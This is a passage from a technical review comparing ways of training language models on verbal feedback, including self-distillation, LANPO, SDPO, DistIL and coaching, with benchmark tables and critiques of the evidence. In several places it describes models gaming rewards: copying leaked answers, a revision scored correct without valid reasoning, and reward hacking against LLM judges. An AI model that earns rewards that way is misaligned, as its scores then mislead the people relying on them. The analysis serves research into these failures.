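Both methods beat GRPO by more than 40 points on the 200 test puzzles, where chance would typically shift a score by no more than about seven points. But the test puzzles come from the same generator as the training puzzles, so these scores show mastery of a narrow task.

The improvements in mathematics are modest. On MATH-500, self-distillation adds two to four points to GRPO, and feedback modelling adds four to eight. The AIME results are too close to distinguish the methods, because the largest lead over GRPO, three points, is less than one extra problem.

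The writing results are the most relevant to subjective feedback, because an LLM judge provides the reward in those experiments. LitBench tests the model on the kind of task it trained on, so part of the gain may come from learning what earns high scores from such judges. WritingBench is a stricter test because the model trained only on stories, while the benchmark covers about 1,000 tasks in areas such as law, finance and education. Its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer against a rubric for that prompt. Self-distillation still beat GRPO on WritingBench, by 0.79 points on a ten-point scale.

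Song and colleagues also compared their methods with Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve the wording of the prompt without changing the model's parameters. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO and close to feedback modelling. On WritingBench it scored 5.30, below the untrained model, so instructions that worked for stories evidently didn't suit other kinds of writing. On Knights and Knaves it stayed at 5.5%, so better instructions didn't give the model a skill it lacked.

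Two-turn GRPO usually did little to improve first answers, even though the same critic commented on every wrong attempt, so access to a strong critic was not enough. Binary Matrix was an exception, where two-turn GRPO reached 95.0% and ordinary GRPO reached 12.5%. The untrained model solved one of these puzzles in a thousand, so over 99% of its first groups of eight would have contained no right answer. Revisions gave it more chances to succeed, and the skill may have carried over to first answers because the same parameters produce both. It is unclear why this didn't happen on Shortest Path.

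### How much comes from the larger critic

The critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the model that learned from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, transferred through its critiques.

Scores for second answers help show how much the critic contributed. On MATH-500, the untrained model got 37.6% of problems right at first and 58.3% after one critique, a larger gain than GRPO training produced. After self-distillation, the model got 54.8% or 59.8% right on its first answers, depending on the training set, which is about as well as the untrained model did with the critic's help.

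On the puzzles, however, critiques raised the untrained model's accuracy only from 5.8% to 11.9% on Knights and Knaves and made no difference on the other two. The critic may have had the solutions, but the model couldn't yet use its critiques. Two-turn GRPO trained the model to use them on Shortest Path, where its second answers reached 83.6% accuracy while its first answers stayed at 38.4%. With self-distillation, second answers reached 89.2% and first answers 83.0%. Self-distillation appears to transfer most of the ability to revise into the first answer, as its design suggests.

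Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500, so the critiques contributed more than a verdict. The experiment doesn't show whether they helped by diagnosing the mistake or by supplying a solution, because the single sentence does neither.

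Song and colleagues didn't try a smaller critic or train directly on the large model's own solutions, either of which would help explain the gains. They recommend text feedback partly because developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to imitate. But the critic in this experiment was stronger than the model in training and could probably have written many of the solutions itself. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work when the critic is only about as capable as the model in training.

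### When the critique contains the answer

The critic receives the problem and the model's solution, but no reference answer. A capable critic can still solve the problem and include the answer in its critique. This is called *answer leakage*, and it occurs in two of the examples Song and colleagues publish.

In a Shortest Path puzzle, the model's first answer was that no route existed. The critique listed every cell on a valid route. To revise its answer, the model only had to convert the list into the moves "right, down, down, down".

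In the second example, the model had to find the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. It used the right method but added wrongly, and the critique gave the correct total, 56,841. In its revision, the model repeated the addition and got 56,861. It then wrote "No, we must do it precisely" and stated the critic's figure without further working. Training on this revision without the critique teaches the model to replace a wrong total with the right one, but not how to find it.

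A revision with a correct final answer can be a poor training example even if nothing leaks. In one Knights and Knaves puzzle, the critique pointed out the model's circular argument and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions. The revision ran to 14 steps, most of which only said to analyse the statements or eliminate possibilities. It never carried out the elimination, yet its final answer was right. A reward that checks only the final answer would score this revision as fully correct.

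The model learned something general despite the leaked answers. It did much better on puzzles it had never seen, which it couldn't have solved by remembering answers. A complete route through a grid may even be a useful worked example. But a critique that includes one is a demonstration, so its success is little evidence of whether comments that only point out faults, such as "The opening is stiff", would work.

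In subjective tasks, the comment can leak facts instead of answers. Suppose a user complains that a cover letter leaves out the two years they worked in Lisbon, and the revised letter includes them. If the original request didn't mention those years, training the model to write the revised letter from that request alone teaches it to invent parts of a person's career. A complaint about a stiff opening is safer to train on, because the model could have written a livelier one without new information.

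Developers can tell the critic not to give the solution, and they can discard critiques that contain the reference answer. Searching for that answer won't catch a critique that supplies every step except the last, or a user's comment that adds a new fact. In those cases, someone has to check whether the task alone contains enough information to justify the revision.

### Language for exploration, numbers for the update

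In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of leakage by putting the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems was no better than with GRPO. Unlike in the self-distillation of Song and colleagues, the model trained with the answer still in its prompt, so it could earn the reward by copying, which is useless when the prompt contains only the problem.

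Showing the model correct solutions to other problems helps a finished model at test time, but in training it did no better than GRPO. The model often solved the problem directly without using the examples, because this was easier and earned the same reward.

Their method, Language-And-Numerical Policy Optimization (LANPO), uses two kinds of text that are meant to avoid these failures:

- **The model's own earlier attempt.** The model reviews the attempt step by step and writes a better solution, but nobody tells it whether the attempt was right.
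- **Lessons from similar problems.** The model summarises its past solutions as general principles and common mistakes. A filter selects lessons from closely related problems, and the prompt tells the model to assess them before it starts.

The update is then the same as in GRPO, apart from a KL penalty and the text *e* in the prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, e)\big]$$

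The text influences which solutions the model tries, but only the scalar reward determines which become more likely. A bad lesson can waste an attempt, but the model won't learn to follow it unless the answer earns a reward. LANPO never trains the model to give a revised answer from the task alone, but it leaves the text *e* empty in a share of the rollouts, half by default, so that the model also practises without help.

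Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 3,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3 to teach them to write and use such text. They then trained the models on about 17,000 competition problems. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests when the prompt contained only the problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| LANPO, own attempts | 44.3% | 64.0% |
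| LANPO, lessons | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| LANPO, both | 44.1% | 62.9% |

The gains are between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Combining the two kinds of text worked worse than using either alone. The paper's text gives 47.4% as the smaller model's score with the combination, but its results table lists that score for the model trained on lessons alone. That model also had lessons in its prompt during the test, so the figure doesn't measure performance without feedback.

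The filter helps mainly when the model will be given lessons in use. With lessons in the test prompt, the filter raised the smaller model's average from 46.4% to 47.4%. With only the problem in the prompt, it lowered the average from 45.6% to 44.7%.

The smaller model's score also depended on the share of rollouts that included its own earlier attempts. At 25%, it scored 42.9%, almost the same as with GRPO. It scored 43.6% at 50% and reached the 44.3% in the table at 75%. Training collapsed at higher shares. A later version, *Bootstrapping Language and Numerical Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, also reports improvements in coding.

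LANPO uses no outside critic during reinforcement learning, and its gains are much smaller than the gains Song and colleagues report on puzzles. A strong critic's knowledge may account for much of the difference. But the two groups used different models, and on mathematics, the only subject both tested, both report gains of a few points.

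## Scoring each token of an answer with the feedback in view

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, trains on feedback without asking for a revised answer. The feedback-conditioned teacher writes nothing. It only assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the answer that the policy has already written, and the policy learns from the differences. One round has four steps:

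1. The policy samples an answer *y* to a task *x*.
2. The feedback provider, usually a program that runs the code, returns feedback *f*.
3. The same model processes the answer again with *f* in its prompt, which gives a second set of probabilities for every position in the answer.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities, computed without *f*, toward the second set.

The third step adds little to GRPO's training time, because a model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished answer in parallel, whereas it has to generate an answer one token at a time.

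### The loss and the advantage of a token

The loss adds up the KL divergences between policy and teacher over all positions *t* in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes the optimiser treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by removing the feedback's effect on those probabilities.

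Write π for the policy's probabilities at one position and *q* for the teacher's. The divergence there is the sum of π log(π/q) over the vocabulary, and its gradient has two parts. One is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1. The other is an ordinary policy gradient in which each possible next token *v* has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

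A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if the feedback makes it less likely. Developers can therefore add SDPO to an existing GRPO program mainly by replacing the advantages.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. Qwen3-8B answered with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so following the feedback means removing the `+ 1`. The table's probabilities for the token after `range(1, n` are illustrative.

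| Next token | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.75 | +2.24 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |

Training makes `+` less likely here and `)` more likely, although the policy never wrote `)` at this point. The comment hardly changes the probabilities of tokens such as `def` and `return`, so their advantages are close to zero.

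If two of eight answers passed and this one failed, GRPO would instead give every token in it a score of −0.25, including `def` and `return`. The closing bracket would become more likely only because `+` became less likely.

The comment in this example adds a requirement that the task doesn't state, since someone who asks for the numbers from 1 to *n* may well want *n* included. After training, the model may leave out *n* for the next user too. The complaint about the missing years in Lisbon has the same problem. An error message carries less of this risk, because hardly anyone wants a program that crashes.

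SDPO also depends on how the model interprets a comment. In Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy, "stiff" in the prompt leads to a stiff letter, because the comment describes the answer that follows. SDPO needs the same comment to lead to a less stiff letter, so its prompt presents the feedback as a response to an unsuccessful earlier attempt and ends with an instruction to solve the original question correctly. If the model still took the comment as a description of the coming answer, training would reinforce the fault.

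### What goes into the teacher's prompt

The feedback in the teacher's prompt can be output from the environment, such as an error message or a failed test, or a correct solution that the policy found in another attempt at the same problem. In the published template, the solution takes priority, so error messages appear only when every attempt fails. If one of eight programs passes, the teacher for the other seven gets that program and no error messages. The teacher for the passing program gets that same program as its solution, so training makes the program more likely.

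A correct program is a demonstration, so SDPO's gains may not come from verbal feedback. Hübotter and colleagues measured the effects of demonstrations and verbal feedback separately on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 27.9% before training. The table shows how often the teacher solved the problems when it wrote answers itself, and how well the policy did after up to 60 training steps.

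| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Environment output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The policy's own correct solutions | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With environment output alone, SDPO did no better than GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. The output helped much more when combined with solutions, adding 5.7 points. This is plausible because solutions are available only for problems the policy can sometimes solve, while error messages also help with the rest.

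Adding the original attempt to the prompt made the teacher worse. Its new programs produced the same environment output as the failed attempt 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the attempt in the prompt. The trained policy's answers also became less varied.

### How fast the teacher may change

The teacher and the policy are the same model, so each update to the policy also changes the teacher. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change at full speed, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. They tried three remedies:

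- **Freezing the teacher.** It keeps the model's initial parameters throughout. The best accuracy was 48.8%.
- **Averaging the parameters.** The teacher has its own parameters θ′, and each update moves them 1% of the way toward the policy's, so θ′ becomes 0.99θ′ + 0.01θ. After 80 updates, the initial parameters still have a weight of 45%. The best accuracy was 49.3%.
- **Averaging the log-probabilities.** The teacher's log-probability for each token is 99% that of the initial teacher and 1% that of the current one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best accuracy was 50.6%.

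Averaging the parameters requires memory for a second copy of the model, while averaging the log-probabilities requires an extra pass through the initial model. A teacher that improves during training scored 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than a frozen one, but with three runs per method and standard errors of up to 0.9 points, that lead could be chance. This is too weak to support the paper's claim that an improving teacher is a critical component of SDPO. The results clearly show only that the teacher shouldn't change quickly.

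The trained policy can become more accurate than its teacher was at the start (48.3% against 42.5% in the previous table). This may be possible even with a frozen teacher, because more of the teacher's prompts contain a correct solution as the policy solves more problems.

### Which divergence, and over how many tokens

SDPO's standard loss is a reverse KL divergence (policy first). Developers can also use forward KL (teacher first) or the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares both distributions with their average *m*:

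$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + q)$$

Hübotter and colleagues used reverse KL for code. For science questions, they tried forward KL and Jensen-Shannon and chose the latter.

The direction changes which corrections the policy learns fastest. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the gradient of the loss shows how strongly training pushes each score:

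$$\text{reverse KL: } \pi(v)\big[A(v) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } q(v) - \pi(v)$$

In the `range` example, reverse KL pushes the score of `)` up by 0.27 and forward KL pushes it up by 0.67. The gap is far larger if the policy almost never writes the better token. If the policy gave `)` a probability of 0.001 and `+` almost all the rest, reverse KL would push the score of `)` up by 0.008 and forward KL would push it up by 0.75.

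*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same contrast. Forward KL penalises a policy for giving too little probability to tokens that the teacher assigns substantial probability, while reverse KL penalises it for writing tokens that the teacher assigns very low probability. Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, which protects against extreme gradients when the two distributions barely overlap.

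Strong corrections can also destabilise training. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) compared the three divergences in on-policy distillation into a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training with forward KL collapsed, Jensen-Shannon was moderately stable, and reverse KL was the most stable and gave the best results on AIME 2024. According to the paper, training collapsed because forward KL forces a small model to cover everything the teacher might write, starting from text the small model wrote itself.

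Comparing the full distributions would take a great deal of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an answer of 8,192 tokens, each copy of the model produces 1.2 billion probabilities. SDPO keeps only the policy's *K* most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest into one entry, like the last row of the `range` table. Hübotter and colleagues set *K* to 20 for code and 100 for science. The drawback is that the right token has no advantage of its own when it is outside the policy's top *K*.

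### Adding the scalar reward

GRPO's advantages come directly from the reward, while SDPO's depend on how well the teacher uses the feedback. A developer can combine them:

$$A = \lambda A^{\mathrm{GRPO}} + (1 - \lambda) A^{\mathrm{SDPO}}$$

With λ = 0.9, the combination did considerably better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B but slightly worse on Qwen3-8B. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that a scalar reward can harm a strong model.

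The choice of λ may be a simpler explanation. In the `range` example, `+` would get an advantage of about −0.38 and `def` about −0.23, so the combination restores most of GRPO's penalty on harmless tokens. A smaller λ would reduce this effect, but the published comparison uses only 0.9.

### Results on code

LiveCodeBench v6 has 131 programming problems from contests between February and May 2025. After 80 training steps, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers, and most of its lead came from medium and hard problems.

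Both methods used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. The scores therefore measure how well the model solves problems it has practised, and don't show whether it has become better at programming in general. Adhinarta and colleagues later compared the two methods on unseen problems.

GRPO trained on the same problems as SDPO, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. But the environment's messages also list the inputs and expected outputs of failed tests, which SDPO's teacher could use and GRPO could not. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scores 40.5% on the public leaderboard, means little because Sonnet 4 got that score without training on these problems with their tests.

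Hübotter and colleagues also tested whether SDPO's lead comes from the information in the feedback or from assigning credit to individual tokens. When they averaged all the advantages in an answer into one number, as in GRPO, SDPO still beat GRPO. A version that used only the most likely token at each position did better, and one that used the 100 most likely did best. Both the information and the finer credit assignment seem to help, at least on problems the model had practised.

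SDPO's lead over GRPO was small on the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. On the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A weak model gains little from having an error message in its prompt, so it makes a poor teacher. This makes it hard to test the method on a small model first, because a failure there is weak evidence about larger models.

### Results on science and tool use

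Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO without any text from the environment. The teacher's prompt contained only the policy's own correct answers to the same question. The tasks were answering undergraduate science questions and choosing the right software tool for a request, with separate questions for training and testing. The best accuracy within five hours of training averaged 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO.

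| Subject | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | Olmo-3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

These entries average 70.0% for SDPO and 66.8% for GRPO, which differ slightly from the published figures. Most of the gap comes from chemistry with Olmo, where SDPO leads by 23 points. Across the other nine comparisons, its average lead is one point. When the team tuned the settings separately for each model and subject, GRPO's score for chemistry with Olmo rose to 67.7%, which nearly halved the gap there.

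SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, so they took less compute to generate, and they were usually at least as accurate. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, repeated a calculation four times, wrote "Wait I'm going in circles" and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens.

The same tendency can do harm in mathematics. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO becomes unstable there because it suppresses words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SDPO's score dropped to zero within 20 steps. A base model has had little training in following instructions, so it may also be worse at using the feedback in the teacher's prompt.

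### Effects on other abilities

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. Hübotter and colleagues evaluated the models trained on LiveCodeBench on four other tests and compared them with a model they had fine-tuned on the teacher's correct answers. This fine-tuning resembles imitation learning from language feedback, in which the teacher writes complete revisions.

| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GRPO | SDPO |
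|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Difficult user requests (Arena-Hard v2) | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |

SDPO lost an average of 1.1 points on the four other tests, GRPO lost 1.7 and fine-tuning lost 2.1. The differences are small, and all three methods made creative writing worse. The fine-tuned model also scored six points below SDPO on LiveCodeBench, although it needed twice as many generated answers. Song and colleagues' self-distillation might have done better than the fine-tuned model, because it also learns from failed revisions.

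### Training on a single hard problem

SDPO can also train a model on a single problem until the model solves it. Before the first success, GRPO can't improve the model and SDPO's teacher has no correct solution in its prompt, so all of SDPO's learning comes from the environment's messages. This setting is therefore the paper's clearest test of text feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues chose 19 hard LiveCodeBench problems. On nine of them, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. For these nine, SDPO reached a 22% chance of success in about a third as many attempts as repeatedly sampling from the unchanged model or continuing a conversation that contained the earlier feedback. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for the conversation.

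The threefold reduction in attempts applies only at the 22% mark. Across the nine problems, SDPO averaged 1,739 attempts per problem, about 20% fewer than the 2,180 for repeated sampling, counting each unsuccessful run as 2,750 attempts. On eight of the 19 problems, SDPO was slower on average than repeated sampling, though sometimes only slightly.

SDPO solved one problem that neither alternative solved, first succeeding after 321 attempts, or about 20 updates. At first, the teacher could not solve this problem even with feedback in its prompt. Evidently, a teacher can improve the next attempts at a problem without being able to solve it.

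### When a better teacher gives a worse update

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that taking a small step toward a better teacher doesn't guarantee a better policy when the objective is reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table below illustrates the paper's counterexample for reverse KL, using cover letters as the three possible answers. The last two columns show the policy's probabilities after one step of size 0.1.

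| Letter | Reward | Policy | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.386 | 0.410 |
| Dull | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.515 |
| **Average reward** | | **0.275** | **0.325** | **0.256** | **0.280** |

The policy writes the decent letter nine times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL penalizes this mismatch most, so training lowers that letter's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the dull letter, because the policy already writes it often, and the average reward falls.

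In general, a small reverse-KL step of size η changes the expected reward by approximately

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left(r(y),\; \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right)$$

where π_T is the teacher. The covariance is positive if the answers that the policy overuses, compared with the teacher, tend to be its better ones. In that case the step lowers the reward, even if the teacher is better on average.

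A forward-KL step changes each probability in proportion to the difference between the teacher's probability and the policy's. The expected reward therefore rises by η times the difference between the teacher's expected reward and the policy's, here 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The dull letter still becomes more likely, because the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the policy does, but the excellent letter's gain outweighs this.

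The counterexample concerns a single step. If the teacher were fixed and the policy were able to match it, reverse KL would also eventually bring the average reward to 0.325, since the divergence is zero only when the two match. In real training this isn't guaranteed, because the feedback in the teacher's prompt changes from answer to answer, and the policy can't match every version of the teacher without seeing that feedback.

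### Distributional DAgger

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose is called DistIL. It builds on DAgger, an algorithm from 2011 in which a learner acts and an expert then supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. DistIL replaces the single right action with the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Its loss is the *forward cross-entropy*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

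At any one position, this pushes the next token's probabilities in the same direction as forward KL, one of the options that Hübotter and colleagues rejected for science questions. DistIL is therefore partly a new argument for an existing version of SDPO.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step improves the policy if the teacher is better on average. The proof holds the distribution of partial answers fixed, assumes that the model's parameters can represent the change, and uses a *natural gradient*, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Actual training uses a different optimiser, so the proof is a reason to try the loss but doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

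If rewards are 1 or 0, the loss has another useful property. Let *p*_T be the teacher's success rate on a task and *p* the policy's. Then

$$-H(\pi_T, \pi_\theta) \le p_T \log p$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy over whole answers. Reducing it raises a lower limit on the logarithm of the policy's success rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, which favours hard tasks where the user can make several attempts.

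DistIL can also use a person or a closed commercial model as the teacher, because developers can estimate the cross-entropy from tokens the teacher writes. SDPO, by contrast, needs the teacher's probabilities.

### Credit for earlier choices

Suppose a cover letter begins "There are three reasons why I am the right candidate", and the user says the letter is too long. The comment may hardly change the probability of that sentence, but it makes the third reason much less likely. SDPO compares the probabilities with and without the comment at each position, taking the text before it as given, so it would discourage the third reason but not the opening that led to it.

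DistIL adds a term that passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_{\tau > t} H_\tau\Big]$$

*H*_τ is the cross-entropy at a later position τ. Training reduces the loss, so it makes a token less likely if that token tends to lead to text on which the teacher and policy disagree. In practice, DistIL averages the later cross-entropies so that long answers don't get larger penalties.

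Agrawal and colleagues construct a problem with two consecutive choices to show that this term can matter. Training without the term ends with a reward of 1/3, and training with it reaches 2/5. But the example favours their method. The term lowers the probability of option *a* from 1/3 to 1/5, because the policy can't match the teacher's behaviour after choosing *a*, and this raises the reward because the problem rewards option *b*. If it rewarded *a* instead, adding the term would lower the reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

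The experiments are inconclusive too. Hübotter and colleagues tried the corresponding term for reverse KL and found no measurable benefit. Agrawal and colleagues found that DistIL did worse and was less stable without its term, but they report this comparison only for materials science.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the full method with SDPO and GRPO. The science scores are averages over chemistry, physics, biology and materials science.

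| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science, Olmo-3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 71.1% |

DistIL leads in every row, but the same method can score quite differently in two papers. In biology, SDPO with Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% in the DistIL paper and 56.8% in the original study. That 6.8-point gap is more than twice DistIL's average lead over SDPO in science. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL's 48.2% is slightly below the 48.8% that Hübotter and colleagues reported for SDPO, though the two teams sampled answers with different settings. Testing the models on problems they had practised again weakens the LiveCodeBench comparison.

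The AIME results come from models trained on 738 maths problems chosen for their difficulty. The models trained with GRPO never received a reward on these problems, so their scores are those of the untrained models. The models trained with DistIL could still learn because the teacher's prompt included complete reference solutions. This shows the value of solutions more than of comments. Neither paper tests feedback from users or LLM judges, and Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO would help with open-ended writing.

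## Using verbal feedback for writing, conversation and agent behaviour

SDPO's teacher did best when its prompt included a correct solution and error messages. A task like writing a cover letter has neither, so the teacher has to rely on opinions. Since early 2026, researchers have tried using replies from users, advice from a coaching model, and hints at particular points in an agent's run. With each of these, they have to decide how much a comment on one answer should change the answers other people get.

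### Advice from a coach

Ye and colleagues ask a judge that scores answers against a rubric to write general advice as well. Their method, *experiential learning*, trains on the advice and ignores the score:

1. The policy answers a request.
2. The coach assesses the answer against each criterion in a rubric, then turns the assessment into advice for similar tasks.
3. Training moves the policy toward a teacher, using reverse KL as SDPO does. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with the advice in its prompt.

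In one example, a user asked for a chapter of a Morocco travel guide, and the policy wrote about an "amazing country with amazing food and amazing culture". The coach advised using varied, specific descriptions instead of repeating superlatives. This advice is general enough that it would improve a chapter on another country, such as Peru, just as much.

Ye and colleagues trained models on 7,500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each request. They compared coaching to GRPO, where the reward was a 1–10 rating against the same rubrics. The judge or coach was either the original policy or GPT-4o. The test prompts contained no advice.

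| Policy | Judge or coach | Training | WildChat | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | None | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| | Itself | GRPO | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| | Itself | Coaching | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| | GPT-4o | GRPO | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| | GPT-4o | Coaching | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
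| Olmo-3-7B | – | None | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
| | Itself | GRPO | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| | Itself | Coaching | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| | GPT-4o | GRPO | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| | GPT-4o | Coaching | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

Coaching scores higher than GRPO in 18 of the 20 comparisons and ties in one. It scores lower on AlpacaEval when GPT-4o coaches Qwen3-8B. Its leads are small on WildChat, where the test requests resemble the training requests, and larger on WildBench, whose scale runs from −100 to 100.

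GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and scored every test, so its preferences affect both training and evaluation. The Olmo results may reflect this. Replacing Olmo with GPT-4o as the coach raised the WildChat score, for which GPT-4o applies its own rubrics, but lowered the other four. Ye and colleagues say they saw the same trends with a stronger evaluator, but they don't give its scores.

Each score is also the average of the three best checkpoints (saved versions of the model) out of only about eight per run. This raises the scores of both methods and favours the method whose scores fluctuate more. The paper gives no margins of error, so a lead of 0.3 points on WildChat could easily be due to chance.

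### Does the advice need to be about the answer?

A second experiment varied the text in the teacher's prompt, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the coach. It measured how much the policy forgot by its IFEval score for following format instructions.

| What the policy learns from | WildChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| The judge's score (GRPO) | 67.7 | 67.6 |
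| Teacher with the full assessment | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Teacher with only the rubric | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Teacher with one of nine stock phrases | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Teacher with general advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The rubric alone, without any comments on the policy's answer, produced 3.3 of the 3.8 points that the advice gained on WildChat. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing what a good answer to the request needs, which a developer can write down in advance.

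The amount of text also doesn't explain the results. The full assessment contained more detail than the advice but worked less well. The stock phrases, such as "Improve factual accuracy and correctness of claims", could carry about as much information as a ten-point score but did worse. According to Ye and colleagues, an assessment in the prompt makes the teacher write like a critic, and the policy then learns to do the same. When they added the policy's answer to the assessment, training diverged within a few steps.

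Coaching seems to reduce reward hacking. GRPO improved the score more than coaching did on 1,000 of the training requests, but coaching improved it more on new requests. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the richer feedback. The frozen teacher may be just as important, because it keeps the policy close to how the original model would behave if given some advice. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that coaching does not protect against a coach with bad taste.

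Updating the teacher after each pass through the data raised Qwen3-8B's WildChat score from 80.0 to 80.7 but lowered its IFEval accuracy from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in one general request for every four from WildChat, with the original model as the teacher and no advice for the general requests, raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9% and left the WildChat score unchanged. The 0.7-point gain on WildChat hardly justifies the remaining 3.2-point loss on IFEval.

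### Learning from a user's next message

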